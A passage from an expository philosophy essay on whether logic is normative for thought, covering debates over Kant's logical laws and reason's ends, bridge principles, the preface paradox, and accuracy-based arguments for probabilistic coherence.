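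Tolley can therefore explain why a fallacy looks like good reasoning to the person who commits it. But the spectator was thinking about the respondent's nationality, not about his own mind. A child could make the same mistake without any view about whether she had drawn an inference. Tolley's interpretation also makes the spectator's step resemble McHugh and Way's example of a bang on the head that gives someone a new attitude without any reasoning. Yet the spectator could defend his conclusion by citing his premises, and a friend could show him why they do not support it.

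Lu-Adler objects that Tolley treats two kinds of rules alike. Structural rules determine what it takes to form a thought. For example, a judgment has to affirm or deny something. Veridical rules determine whether a thought could be true or an inference valid. Traditional logic recognised 256 ways of arranging a syllogism, only 19 of which were valid. On Lu-Adler's interpretation, someone who uses an invalid arrangement, as the spectator does, follows the structural rules but breaks a veridical one. The distinction is less clear for inferences than for judgments. One of her structural rules is that in the first figure, a basic arrangement of the syllogism, the first premise must be universal and the second affirmative, but an argument in that figure that breaks this rule is also invalid.

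Tolley and Lu-Adler also disagree about an inference Kant discusses in a 1762 essay, "No mind is divisible; all matter is divisible; so no matter is a mind." Kant wrote that this inference works only because the thinker silently turns the first premise into "Nothing divisible is a mind." Tolley concludes that the sequence as stated is not an inference, and that the spectator's sequence must be even further from being one, since no such addition could repair it. Lu-Adler replies that Kant accepted the inference as valid and was asking what made it so. Her explanation fits the essay's aim of showing that some valid forms of syllogism depend on others.

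### The laws as rules of a game

MacFarlane (2000), in *What Does It Mean to Say That Logic Is Formal?*, proposed that the laws of logic are constitutive of thinking and normative for it. Throwing a baseball counts as a pitch only if the rules of baseball apply to the throw. A wild throw in a game can be a bad pitch, but the same throw at a fairground stall is not a pitch. On MacFarlane's interpretation, Kant similarly held that mental activity counts as thinking only if we can assess it by the laws of logic.

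In *The Normativity of Kant's Logical Laws*, Leech (2017) defends this view against Tolley. She compares three kinds of law. The laws of a country are normative, because an illegal action is still an action. The rules for sonnets are constitutive, because a poem of twelve lines is not a sonnet. The laws of football are *constitutive norms*. If a player other than the goalkeeper punches the ball towards the goal, he breaks the rules but is still playing football. If punching the ball did not count as wrong, he would be playing something else.

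The spectator is like the player who punches the ball. He did infer that the respondent was an Englishman, but he inferred it badly. Leech does not need to say that he was also mistaken about his own mind, and she does not suppose that he chose to break a rule. She relies on Wilfrid Sellars's distinction between rules of action, which apply only to someone who understands them, and rules of criticism, which specify how something ought to be. A clock, for instance, ought to keep time, though it does not know this. If thinkers had to know the laws of logic, Leech observes, only logicians and their successful students would be thinkers. She suggests that thinkers need only be open to correction. If a friend points out that the same reasoning would make every man in the room an Englishman, the spectator should be able to see that something has gone wrong.

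Leech's evidence that Kant allowed for illogical thought mostly concerns contradictions:

- In his lectures, Kant says that a cognition that contradicts itself is false. Something has to be there to be false.
- In the *Critique of Pure Reason*, he argues that a certain assumption leads both to the conclusion that the world is finite and to the conclusion that it is infinite. Readers have to understand that contradiction to see why they should give up the assumption.
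- In the *Critique of Judgment*, he describes consistent thinking as an achievement that takes practice. It would take none if inconsistent thinking were impossible.

The remark that a contradiction is "not even a thought" is harder for her to explain. She points out that on the previous page Kant allows someone to affirm a contradictory judgment to see what follows from it, as a mathematician supposes that there is a largest prime. She gives that passage more weight because Kant presents it as the view of the *Critique*. She treats the "not even a thought" remark as an overstatement, though she admits that he seems to be speaking in his own voice there too. She also accepts that Kant never explicitly distinguished constitutive norms from the other kinds of law, and that someone who attributes a more demanding idea of thought to him may reach a different conclusion.

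Evidence about contradictions does not settle what Kant should say about the spectator, because the spectator's two premises and his conclusion are consistent and may all be true. Even if nobody can think a contradiction, people might still be able to draw an invalid inference.

### Laws that describe and prescribe

Mezzadri (2023), in *Kant on the Nature of Logical and Moral Laws*, argues that Kant held both a constitutive and a normative conception of logic. The model is again the moral law, which describes how a holy will acts and prescribes how a human will ought to act. This would explain why Kant used "ought" in his lectures and yet wrote that nothing in the understanding takes place without the laws. The comparison also suggests that the spectator's faulty inference was still an inference, just as an immoral action is still an action. But Tolley could reply that the whole person then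 makes the error, while the understanding still follows its own laws.

Nunez (2021) gives a more detailed account of the mistake. The spectator attempts a certain kind of inference but does not combine his judgments as it requires. His step is a failed exercise of the capacity to reason, as a missed heartbeat is a failure of the heart. This seems a better description than Tolley's because it connects the fallacy with the good inference he was attempting. It also preserves Tolley's point that a fallacy is not just another way of thinking that happens to break the rules.

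One could also apply the constitutive claim to thinking as a whole, though not as an interpretation of Kant. Oza (2020), in *The Value of Thinking and the Normativity of Logic*, assumes that nothing counts as thinking without a general tendency to follow the rules of logic. On this view, the spectator can make several mistakes and still be thinking, as long as his thinking is mostly logical. Someone who drew conclusions at random would not be reasoning at all, even badly. This is a plausible limit on how illogical a thinker can be, but it leaves open how much error is too much.

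### What sets the standard

Of these interpretations, Tolley's is the most favourable to step 2. If the laws of logic only describe thinking, the standards for thinking well or badly have to come from elsewhere, and Tolley suggests that they come from the ends for which people use their thinking. For example, falling into logical illusion counts as a failure only if the person has an interest in knowing what his own mind is doing. Edmund Husserl, whom Tolley quotes in support, thought that the concept of a norm involves a guiding end, and so denied that pure logic is in itself a normative discipline. Tolley adds that morality may require us to think, since we cannot act on principles without thinking, but that brings in the ends Kant believed reason sets for itself.

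If Leech is right, thought has a standard of correctness that does not depend on a prior goal. A defender who has secretly bet on the other team does not want to win, but he still commits a foul if he catches the ball. The rule isn't advice about how to win either, since a handball that the referee misses can help a team win. Similarly, the spectator's fallacy would still be a fallacy even if it helped him win an argument in the bar afterwards. The normative interpretation could also do without a prior goal if the commands of logic were categorical, as Hanna thinks.

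A defender of step 2 can reply that a constitutive standard is itself a kind of aim. Nunez's comparison with the heart seems to support this. We can judge a heart by whether it pumps, or by whether it contributes to the health of the whole body. After Socrates drank the hemlock, his heart may have pumped well while spreading the poison. Nunez thinks we can judge the understanding in two similar ways, by whether it combines ideas coherently and by whether it helps us know things. The prescriptions are the same in both cases, but he holds that it is "the purpose that determines the nature of the normativity". On this view, even the standard for coherent thinking depends on what thinking is for.

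The football comparison gives the defender of step 2 another argument. People come under the rules of football by deciding to play, but nobody decides to become a thinker. Something must still distinguish the spectator from a parrot that has learned to recite his argument. Leech says that thinkers are open to correction, and McHugh and Way would say that people who correct themselves are aiming to get things right.

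Leech could accept both observations without granting that thinkers have a goal in any sense she needs to deny. A heart has a purpose but does not want anything, so the first argument shows at most that thinking has a function. The second succeeds only if being open to correction amounts to having an aim, which Vermaire denies. If having an aim means only being answerable to a standard, step 2 is again close to a truism.

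If Kant's standard contains an aim, it seems closer to coherence, which McHugh and Way rejected as the aim of reasoning, than to truth. Kant wrote that whatever contradicts the rules of logic is false because the understanding thereby contradicts itself. Nunez takes this to mean that the rules are first of all rules for the understanding to agree with itself, which explains why thoughts that break them cannot be true. An instrumentalist starts instead with the value of truth and recommends the rules as a way to reach it. By Kant's standard, the spectator has still made a mistake even if the respondent was born in London, but whether that gives the spectator any reason to care is a further question.

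## Kant on the ends that reason sets for itself

For Kant, the laws of logic belong to the understanding. He treated reason separately, as the capacity to connect the judgments of the understanding and look for the principles behind them, and he thought reason has ends of its own. If so, a person who reasons has a goal that did not come from her desires and that goes beyond getting from one truth to another.

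Kant often wrote that reason has "interests" and "needs". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Kant's Account of Reason* explains that he meant people can use their capacity to reason successfully only under certain conditions, such as recognising its limits and working out its principles.

### From one condition to the next

One answer to the question of why human beings are mortal is that all animals are mortal and human beings are animals. In Kant's terms, the general claim about animals is a condition of the claim about human beings. Watkins (2021), in *Replies to the Comments of Angela Breitenbach, Konstantin Pollok and Janum Sethi*, points out that this does not explain why anyone dies. People die of particular causes, and medical researchers look for those causes and the laws that cover them. On his interpretation, reason is concerned with both kinds of condition: what a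 claim follows from and what makes things happen.

Nisenbaum notes that Kant defined reason as a faculty that seeks the conditions of whatever has conditions, and also the totality of those conditions. Each condition usually has a further condition, so one can keep asking why. The totality of conditions could not depend on anything else, because anything it depended on would be another condition and so already part of it. Kant called something that depends on nothing further the *unconditioned*.

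Nobody could experience such a totality, but in *Critique of Pure Reason* Kant denied that people invent the idea of it arbitrarily, since anyone who tries to complete the series of conditions arrives at it. The mistake, he thought, is to treat this idea of a complete explanation as knowledge. Philosophers who do so can argue equally well that the universe had a beginning in time and that it did not.

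### A principle that directs inquiry

Kant kept the idea as an instruction to go on looking for conditions and to fit what one finds into a single system. He called such a principle *regulative*, meaning that it directs inquiry without describing the objects studied. A *constitutive* principle holds of everything we can experience. Kant's main example is that every event has a cause, which he thought we must assume to have experience at all. But Kleingeld (1998) points out in *Kant on the Unity of Theoretical and Practical Reason* that every event could have a cause even if human beings could not identify the causes and organise them under laws.

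Newton's physics is an example of a successful search for unity. Copernicus had proposed that the Earth orbits the Sun, and Galileo had used a telescope to observe the planets and stars in far more detail than before. Newton's laws of gravity accounted for Copernicus's hypothesis and Galileo's observations, and also applied to all other heavenly bodies. No finite number of observations could prove that these laws hold everywhere, or that the next set of phenomena will also share a common law. General relativity later modified Newton's laws, and physicists then had to look for a way to combine it with quantum mechanics. Even if they never find one, the regulative principle will not be false, because it does not describe nature.

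Kant divided the search for systematic unity into three:

- *Homogeneity*: look for a more general kind that includes things that seem different.
- *Specification*: look for further differences within each kind.
- *Continuity*: look for intermediate kinds between any two.

A chemist follows the first principle by classing copper and iron together as metals, and the second by distinguishing isotopes of copper.

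Kant also claimed that without this search we would have no "sufficient mark of empirical truth". Suppose a woman dreams that she has won the lottery and wakes up believing it. She can validly infer that she has enough money to pay her debts, and further valid inferences from the same belief might not reveal her mistake, however many she makes. To discover it, she has to compare the belief with others, such as those she forms by reading her ticket and the published results. Kant thought that this works because we live in a single world, so all true judgments about it must fit together. But checking the ticket requires only that her beliefs be consistent. It is less clear that anyone needs to look for a common law behind the findings of Copernicus and Galileo to tell truth from dreams.

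### The unconditioned or the whole system

Watkins argued in *Kant on Laws* that specification and continuity follow from reason's search for the unconditioned. He connected them with two claims in Kant's logic lectures, that there is no lowest species and that there is no next species. However finely zoologists divide beetles, they could always divide them further or find a kind between two others. But Kant also said in the lectures that there is a highest concept, that of a possible thing.

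In *Regulative Principles and Kinds of the Unconditioned* (*Kantian Review*, 2021), Breitenbach replied that science has no highest concept either. The concept "possible thing" has no empirical content, and to know that some empirical concept was the highest, we would have to know that nothing in experience fell outside it. So people look for the unconditioned in three directions and cannot reach it in any. She concluded that reason aims at the systematic unity of knowledge as a whole, rather than at any one point in the system. Kant compared this unity to something made according to a plan, in which each part has a purpose.

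Replying in the same journal, Watkins did not fully accept that the three principles apply only to empirical concepts, because one concept can contain another whether or not either is empirical. He was more sympathetic to the proposal about reason's aim, and agreed that systematic unity is different from the unconditioned. But he suggested that someone who found all the conditions, in every direction, would have both, so he called the two aims "essentially complementary".

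This is plausible for a completed inquiry, but nobody completes one, and the aims can conflict along the way. Someone who explained every event as God's will might have gone straight to the unconditioned, but would have learned nothing about how events are connected with one another. On either view, a person could have thousands of true beliefs and never make an invalid inference, yet still be far from what reason aims at.

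### Whether the search is optional

Several interpreters, including Paul Guyer, Patricia Kitcher and Marcus Willaschek, treat the regulative principle as a method for extending scientific knowledge. According to Willaschek, we may choose how far to pursue such knowledge, and it is not irrational to stop inquiring or never start. The principle would then be a hypothetical norm, like Jim's reason to get up early to catch the train.

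Mudd, in *The Demand for Systematicity and the Authority of Theoretical Reason in Kant*, argues that if the principle is a norm at all, it must be categorical. The main argument concerns where the end comes from:

1. Nobody could find the complete unity of knowledge in experience, so the idea of it can come only from reason.
2. Kant held that an end set by reason alone is an end for everyone who has reason.
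3. Hypothetical imperatives concern only ends that people happen to have.
4. So the instruction to seek unity is not a hypothetical imperative.

Mudd also cites Kant's remark that without the law of seeking unity "we would have no reason". If people could stop seeking unity whenever they lost interest in knowledge, reason's own norms would allow them to give up reason.

Mudd answers that the principle requires only that we avoid ways of thinking that would block the pursuit of unity. It does not require everyone to work on a theory of everything, which would be absurd. A person who never wonders about the planets complies with the principle, but the woman who dreamed about the lottery violates it if she insists that her dream was a revelation and that no ticket could count against it. This makes the demand much more reasonable. It also narrows the disagreement with Willaschek, since a person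 can stop inquiring without blocking inquiry.

The main argument is less convincing. Someone could agree that only reason can form the idea of complete unity but deny that everyone must therefore pursue it. Even if only the imagination can form the idea of a unicorn, nobody has a duty to look for one. Kant thought that reason has an authority that imagination lacks, but this is the point in dispute. His own writings also contain evidence against such a duty, since he called the interest of theoretical reason "only conditional", and Kleingeld takes him to hold that nobody is unconditionally required to study nature. Mudd replies that the condition is the value of rational activity as such, which Kant considered unconditional. But then the authority of theoretical reason depends on what Kant says about practical reason.

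### One reason with two uses

Practical reason concerns what to do. Its highest principle is the categorical imperative, which requires people to act only on policies they could also will everyone to follow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who pushes another person aside to get to the front of a queue. His desire to be first explains his action, but it gives nobody else a reason to accept it. Kant thought the categorical imperative applies regardless of what a person wants, and that it also requires us to treat all rational beings as ends in themselves.

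Kant wrote that theoretical and practical reason are "one and the same reason", though he said he had not yet shown this. He also wrote that the two are united by the idea that nature has a purposive order. Some interpreters try to prove that they are the same by pointing out that both aim at systematic unity, one in knowledge and the other in people's policies for action. Kleingeld objects that two separate capacities could share this aim. She interprets Kant's claim that they are the same as another regulative principle. On this reading, people who look for unity everywhere should also look for it among their own mental powers, and so should treat reason as a single capacity without having proved that it is one.

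On her interpretation, Kant's remark about purposive order concerns whether the two uses of reason are in harmony. Morality requires people to bring the world closer to what it ought to be, and they need to believe that nature will allow their efforts to have some effect. Kant thought this need justifies belief in a wise creator who made nature fit for morality. Scientists who look for systematic unity also study nature *as if* an intelligence had ordered it, so the two uses of reason support each other.

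They do not have equal standing, however. Kant held that practical reason has *primacy*, meaning that if theoretical reason can neither prove nor disprove a claim that morality requires us to believe, we should believe it. He applied this to freedom, immortality and the existence of God. Kleingeld explains that the moral grounds are stronger because duty is unconditional. A scientist may use the idea of God only as a guide to research, but a moral agent is entitled to believe that God exists. Few philosophers today accept Kant's arguments for God and immortality, though his argument for freedom has more support.

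### A principle for all reasoning

Onora O'Neill draws a stronger conclusion from the primacy of practical reason. If the categorical imperative is the supreme principle of practical reason, and practical reason has primacy over theoretical reason, then the categorical imperative is the supreme principle of all reasoning. Kant never states this conclusion. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which is sympathetic to O'Neill, cites a footnote in Kant's 1786 essay on orientation in thinking, where he says that using one's own reason means asking whether one's ground for assuming something could become a universal principle for the use of reason. Thinking is an activity, so a principle that governs all our activities should also govern thinking.

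The spectator's fallacy fails this test, because the same rule would make the respondent a Frenchman. The woman who dreamed about the lottery could not recommend that everyone believe their dreams either, because different people's dreams contradict one another. O'Neill connects the test with three of Kant's maxims: to think for oneself, to think from the standpoint of others and to think consistently. On her reading, reasoning involves being answerable to other people, and so respecting them as reasoners whose objections count.

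The argument from primacy has a gap, because practical reason could take priority in a conflict without being the source of theoretical reason's principles. A hospital kitchen may put hygiene before flavour whenever the two conflict, but its recipes do not come from the rules of hygiene. The footnote is better evidence for O'Neill's view, but Vaccarino Bremner's *The Unity of Reason, Reconsidered* raises a historical difficulty. Kant had already stated the categorical imperative in his works of 1785 and 1788, yet both works left finding a principle common to theoretical and practical reason for later. Vaccarino Bremner proposes the principle of purposiveness, which Kant developed in the *Critique of Judgment* of 1790.

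### Thinking for oneself

In *Kant's Account of Epistemic Normativity*, Hadisi agrees with O'Neill that the footnote states the common principle of reason, but denies that this principle is the categorical imperative. Hadisi considers thinking for oneself an epistemic obligation in its own right, and also rejects Kitcher's interpretation, on which people are obliged to follow epistemic rules only because morality requires them to use their talents.

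For example, someone might believe that cats are mammals because of a peculiar feeling. The belief is true, but the feeling has nothing to do with why, and other people could not rely on it. Biology, or a teacher who had learned it from biologists, would give her a ground that anyone could use. Her mistake is not a moral one. On this view, people apply the same general test in moral judgment when they ask whether their grounds for *acting* would hold for every rational being. The moral principle therefore depends on the epistemic one, rather than the reverse.

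In *Religion within the Boundaries of Mere Reason* (1793), Kant imagines a supremely rational being who reasons about how to satisfy its inclinations without ever suspecting that there is a moral law. Kitcher argues that epistemic rules could not oblige such a being, because it would lack the kind of freedom that obligation requires. Hadisi argues that the being does have an epistemic obligation, because it makes judgments and can base them on bad grounds, and that we must therefore think of it as free. The example cannot settle the dispute, because each side relies on a premise the other denies.

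It creates a problem for anyone who thinks good reasoning is enough to make a person moral. Kant adds that people could never arrive at the moral law by clever argument if they did not already find it in themselves. O'Neill could reply that this being has only part of reason.

The disagreement between Hadisi and O'Neill is also partly verbal, since Hadisi uses "epistemic" to cover logic and moral judgment as well as beliefs about the world. Hadisi derives all epistemic norms from pure general logic, and this derivation faces a problem if Tolley is right that Kant's laws of logic are not norms.

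### What a non-Kantian would reject

If Kant is right that reason sets its own ends, and Mudd is right that those ends bind everyone, then reasoners have a goal that does not depend on what they want. That goal is wider than preserving truth, because someone who draws only valid conclusions may still refuse to connect them with anything else she knows. On O'Neill's reading, a full reasoner would already be committed to a principle with moral content, one that forbids jumping queues as well as believing dreams. Step 3 would then hold for a much more demanding goal than truth. But none of this establishes step 2, because the spectator's inference is invalid whether or not anyone is looking for a system.

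David Hume would reject the premise that reason sets ends. He thought reason only works out how to satisfy passions we already have, and that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the world to a scratch on one's finger. A follower of Hume can agree that the search for common laws has been extremely useful and that curious people enjoy it, but will deny that someone who does not care about such laws is irrational.

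A non-Kantian may also deny that duty is unconditional, the premise that gives practical reason its primacy. Kant asks us to imagine a man whose prince threatens to execute him unless he gives false testimony against an honourable person. The man may not know whether he would refuse, but he must admit that he could, because he knows that he ought to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that one could instead attribute his sense of obligation to a Freudian super-ego.

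Finally, someone might accept a universal test for thinking but deny that it leads to one for action. When the burglar sees a curtain move and concludes that the kitchen window is open, he relies on evidence that anyone could use. His inference passes the test even if his plan to rob the house does not. O'Neill would have to show that the burglar reasons badly if he tests his beliefs this way but not his plans. A follower of Hume would say that he may simply want something that other people do not want him to have.

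## Whether a goal of truth yields the rules we accept

The burglar at least wants to know the truth about the windows. Suppose McHugh and Way are right that everyone who reasons aims at truth. If the norms of reasoning depend on that aim, as step 3 requires, we should be able to work out from it which rules are good.

The simplest rule connecting logic with belief is that people ought to believe whatever their beliefs entail. Harman's points about trivial consequences and unreachable theorems count against it. John Broome added that every proposition entails itself, so under this rule people ought to believe whatever they already believe, even if they formed the belief carelessly.

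### Principles that connect logic with belief

MacFarlane uses the term *bridge principle* for any principle that connects logical consequence with what people ought to believe. As Steinberger explains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, MacFarlane generated 18 of them by varying three features:

- Logic may impose an obligation, give a permission, or give a reason that other reasons can outweigh.
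- The principle may favour believing the conclusion, or only oppose disbelieving it.
- The obligation, permission or reason may concern the conclusion alone, the premises and the conclusion separately, or the combination of attitudes.

MacFarlane eventually endorsed the principle that if some premises entail a conclusion, one ought not to both believe the premises and disbelieve the conclusion. For example, one ought not to believe that Mara is in Lisbon, and that if she is in Lisbon she is in Portugal, while believing that she is outside Portugal. One can comply by giving up a premise or by having no view about the conclusion, so nobody has to believe every trivial consequence of their beliefs. The principle also avoids Broome's difficulty, because the fact that a proposition entails itself implies only that one should not both believe and disbelieve it.

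The aim of truth seems to explain this principle, because anyone who violates it is certain to be wrong about something. A norm of believing only truths also implies a norm of consistency, since inconsistent beliefs cannot all be true.

### The preface paradox

A paradox that D. C. Makinson published in 1965 shows that it can be reasonable to have beliefs that cannot all be true. Suppose a historian writes a book containing 100 claims. She has researched each one so carefully that it has a probability of 0.99, and the truth of some claims doesn't affect the probability of the others. The probability that all 100 are true is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. She therefore writes in the preface that the book contains at least one mistake. She now believes each of the 100 claims but disbelieves that they are all true, which MacFarlane's principle forbids.

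The step from the 100 claims to their conjunction is truth-preserving, so it seems to be good reasoning by McHugh and Way's definition, yet it leads from well-supported beliefs to a poorly supported one. McHugh can blame the starting beliefs when someone validly infers an absurdity from contradictory ones, but he can't do so here, because the historian has excellent grounds for every claim she starts from.

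MacFarlane accepts that the historian has conflicting obligations and will violate one of them whatever she does. Others think that logic gives her some reason to believe the conjunction, but that her knowledge of her own fallibility outweighs it. A third group thinks she has no such reason.

A more common response is to replace all-or-nothing beliefs with *credences*, degrees of belief between 0 and 1. Hartry Field proposes a bridge principle for them. If A₁, …, Aₙ ⊨ C, then a person's credences ought to satisfy

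cr(C) ≥ cr(A₁) + … + cr(Aₙ) − (n − 1).

The uncertainty of a valid argument's conclusion (the amount by which its credence falls short of 1) should be no greater than the sum of the premises' uncertainties. With a single premise, one should be at least as confident that Mara is in Portugal as that she is in Lisbon. With two premises at 0.99, credence in the conclusion should be at least 0.98. With 100 such premises the minimum is 0, so the historian may doubt the conjunction as much as she likes. This is a better account of truth-preservation than the all-or-nothing principle, because it explains why short valid arguments are usually safe and long ones may not be.

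Credences that obey the laws of probability automatically satisfy Field's principle. But we still need to explain why anyone who wants the truth should have credences like that.

### Joyce's accuracy argument

In 1998 the philosopher James Joyce argued that credences violating the laws of probability are further from the truth than they need to be. Williams, in *Accuracy, Logic and Degree of Belief*, thinks this argument offers a plausible way to explain the value of consistency through a goal we already understand, instead of assuming that people ought to be logical.

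The argument requires a measure of distance from the truth. A common one is the Brier score:

B(c, w) = Σ (c(X) − w(X))².

Here c(X) is the person's credence in a proposition X, and w(X) is 1 if X is true and 0 if it is false. The sum covers all the propositions under consideration. A score of 0 is perfect, and higher scores are worse.

Suppose Mara has a credence of 0.6 that it will rain and 0.6 that it will not. Her credences are incoherent, meaning they violate the laws of probability, because the two should add up to 1.

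| Credences in rain and no rain | Score if it rains | Score if it stays dry |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.6 | 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52 | 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 | 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 |

Mara can work out without looking at the sky that the second pair is more accurate. Decision theorists say that one option *dominates* another if it does better whatever happens. Incoherent credences can also cost money. Mara might pay 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it rains and another 60 cents for one worth a dollar if it doesn't, and so lose 20 cents either way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* distinguishes such betting arguments from arguments like Joyce's, which consider only how well the credences represent the world.

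A graph shows why this works. If one axis is the credence in rain and the other is the credence in no rain, the two possible outcomes are the points (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the coherent pairs form the straight line between them. Mara's pair lies off the line. The nearest point on the line, (0.5, 0.5), is closer to both ends than her pair is. By Pythagoras's theorem, her pair's squared distance from either end (0.52) equals the nearest point's squared distance from that end (0.50) plus the squared distance between the two pairs (0.02).

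Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, proved a general version. For any incoherent set of credences, some coherent set has a better score in every possible case. For a coherent set, no other set does at least as well in every case. The theorem assumes that:

- the person has credences in a finite number of propositions;
- the total score is the sum of the scores for each proposition;
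- the scoring rule is continuous, so that the score doesn't suddenly jump as a credence changes;
- the rule is *strictly proper*, meaning that someone whose credence is p expects a better score from p than from any other number.

Suppose, using the numbers from one of their examples, that someone has a credence of 0.95 that Mara is in Lisbon but only 0.55 that she is in Portugal.

| Where Mara is | Score for 0.95 Lisbon, 0.55 Portugal | Score for 0.6 Lisbon, 0.9 Portugal |
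|---|---|---|
| In Lisbon | 0.205 | 0.17 |
| Elsewhere in Portugal | 1.105 | 0.37 |
| Outside Portugal | 1.205 | 1.17 |

The incoherent credences would do better only if Mara were in Lisbon but not in Portugal. That case is impossible because the inference from Lisbon to Portugal preserves truth, so the table has no row for it. This argument comes close to deriving the importance of preserving truth from the goal of truth.

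But the derivation depends heavily on the scoring rule. If we used plain distances instead of squared ones, Mara's 0.6 and 0.6 would get a penalty of 1 in either case, and so would 0.5 and 0.5. No coherent pair would do better than hers in both cases. Defenders of Joyce's argument can reject plain distance because it is not proper, meaning that someone can expect a lower penalty from changing a credence without any new evidence. For example, someone with a credence of 0.6 in rain would expect a penalty of 0.48 for keeping it and only 0.47 for raising it to 0.65. That is a good reason to reject plain distance, but it does not come from the aim of truth alone, since both measures give a perfect score to someone who is certain of every truth.

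According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms*, some philosophers have proposed conditions that only the Brier score satisfies, but most arguments of this kind now just assume that the scoring rule is strictly proper. The other assumptions may matter less. Pettigrew, Nielsen and Pruss showed that the total score need not be the sum of the scores for individual propositions, and *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules* (2021) looks for the weakest condition that could replace continuity.

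### Accuracy and evidence

Suppose now that a reliable forecaster has told Mara that the chance of rain is 60 per cent. She should keep her credence of 0.6 in rain and lower her credence in no rain to 0.4. But if it stays dry, this change will make her less accurate, with a score of 0.72 instead of 0.52. Every coherent pair that beats her original pair whether or not it rains has a credence in rain of between about 0.49 and 0.51, so none matches the forecast. Mara can therefore learn from the theorem that something is wrong with her credences, but not which ones she should have instead.

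Kenny Easwaran and Branden Fitelson have questioned whether a goal of accuracy can account for norms about evidence. As Meacham explains, Joyce and Richard Pettigrew reply that accuracy arguments can justify those norms too, and that these arguments are compatible with the ones for coherence. Meacham challenges their reply. Coherence alone is not enough to satisfy norms about evidence, since someone standing in a downpour could have a credence of 0.01 in rain and 0.99 in no rain, and no other pair would dominate hers.

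### How bad it is to be wrong

A goal of truth raises another problem for all-or-nothing beliefs, because the two parts of Foley's goal, believing truths and avoiding errors, can conflict. Suppose a person gains R points for being right about a proposition, loses W points for being wrong, and scores 0 for suspending judgment. She expects to gain by believing it only if her credence in it is above W / (R + W). If W is three times R, the threshold is 0.75, and if W is 99 times R, it is 0.99.

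Wanting the truth does not determine the right threshold for belief. To support a rule about when to believe something, that goal must be combined with a view about how bad mistakes are.

In *Veritism and the Normativity of Logic*, Shoaibi uses this kind of scoring to test what he calls the *extrinsic view*, that people should follow logic because doing so serves some further epistemic good, usually truth. Let R be 1 and W be 3. Someone who believes both premises of a valid argument and disbelieves its conclusion must be wrong about at least one of the three, so she scores at most 2 − 3 = −1. She would always do better by suspending judgment about all three. The historian, by contrast, scores 97 if none or just one of her 100 claims is false, and she would do better by suspending judgment about everything only if at least 26 were false. So the extrinsic view can explain why inconsistency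 is usually irrational without implying that the historian is irrational.

Shoaibi still thinks it fails. In his example, a trusted friend has told Yaya that her key is in one of two drawers, and she has seen that it is not in the first. If she also believes that it is not in the second, she is certain to score better by suspending judgment about all three claims. But if she stopped believing her friend, she would also have to reconsider whether her friend is reliable, and perhaps whether the key is in the house. She may therefore be unable to rationally adopt the dominating set of beliefs. Shoaibi compares her to someone who needs to strip a wire but has no wire stripper. Knowing that the tool would work better than his teeth does not help him decide what to do.

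Yaya would naturally conclude that the key is in the second drawer, but this might not improve her score either. If her friend was lying and the key is in neither drawer, she will have two false beliefs instead of one. A defender of the extrinsic view could answer that the scores are for assessing Yaya, not advising her, much as Wrenn thinks that a rule can apply to someone without guiding her. That would explain why her beliefs are defective, but not how logic helps her work out where to look, which is what Shoaibi wants to understand.

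Niko Kolodny avoids the problem by denying that there is any requirement to be consistent as such. Suppose Yaya believes both that the key is in the second drawer and that it is not. Her evidence cannot support both beliefs, and on Kolodny's view her only mistake is to hold a belief that her evidence does not support. Broome replies that this assumes evidence never leaves a person free to believe either of two contradictory things. Kolodny's proposal also gives limited support to step 3, since Kelly's example of Russell's handedness suggests that people can have reasons to follow evidence without having the goal of truth.

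### Truths that nobody can believe

In *Should You Believe the Truth?*, Carr argues that even the norm of believing all and only truths cannot be right. Suppose that it is raining and Mara does not believe that it is. The norm requires her to believe both that it is raining and that she does not believe it is raining. But if she believed both, the second belief would be false, so she would violate the norm by doing what it requires.

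The alternative rule that Mara ought to believe whatever she would believe if she knew everything has absurd consequences. If she knew everything, she would correctly believe that she did, so the actual Mara ought to believe this about herself, though it is false. She would also know how to cure cancer, and would believe either that she was about to share the cure or that she was letting people die by keeping it to herself. The actual Mara ought then to believe one of these things too.

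Asking only for the most accurate attitudes possible does not solve the problem. If it is raining and Mara does not believe it, the most accurate attitudes she can have are to suspend judgment about whether it is raining and reject the claim that it is not. These attitudes are incoherent, because someone who suspends judgment about whether it is raining should also suspend judgment about whether it is not. In such cases, maximising accuracy conflicts with the coherence that Joyce wanted it to justify.

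Carr objects to the obvious response of excluding beliefs about one's own beliefs, because they are hard to separate from other beliefs. Whether Mara is secretive, for example, depends partly on what she believes and doesn't tell people. Carr concludes that there is no general obligation to believe the truth. But she allows that true beliefs may be valuable, and that it may be irrational to have beliefs that other beliefs dominate.

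This is a serious objection to a norm that covers every truth at once. It has much less force against McHugh and Way's General Rule, which applies only when someone revises her attitudes. If Mara looks out of the window, she can come to believe that it is raining and stop believing that she has no such belief.

### One falsehood for many truths

If true beliefs are a good that people should produce, it might be worth accepting one false belief to gain many true ones. Roderick Firth raised this objection in 1981, and Selim Berker developed it in 2013. Gélineau (2025), in *The true, the good and the justified*, discusses an atheist researcher who wants a grant from a religious foundation that funds only people who believe in God. The grant would let her discover many important truths. If a belief is justified whenever it does the most to promote true belief overall, she would be justified in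 believing in God even though she thinks the evidence is strongly against it, and few people would accept that conclusion.

Foley could exclude this case, since his goal concerns only what a person believes now. Berker objects that such restrictions are arbitrary. If having true beliefs is what matters, it is hard to see why next year's beliefs should not count.

Berker also gives a counterexample to reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually leads to true beliefs. Since most whole numbers are not prime, someone who always answers "not prime" will usually be right, but that does not justify her in believing that 7 is not prime. Gélineau doubts that people have a mental process that deals only with primes. He adds that Alvin Goldman, who introduced reliabilism, had already ruled that a belief is unjustified if the person would not have formed it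 using a better method available to her. Here she could have tried dividing 7 by smaller numbers.

Trade-offs are less strange for groups. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Consequentialism* mentions philosophers of science who explain how science as a whole can succeed even if individual scientists act irrationally. But a scientist who stubbornly believes an unlikely theory is still irrational, even if her stubbornness helps everyone else.

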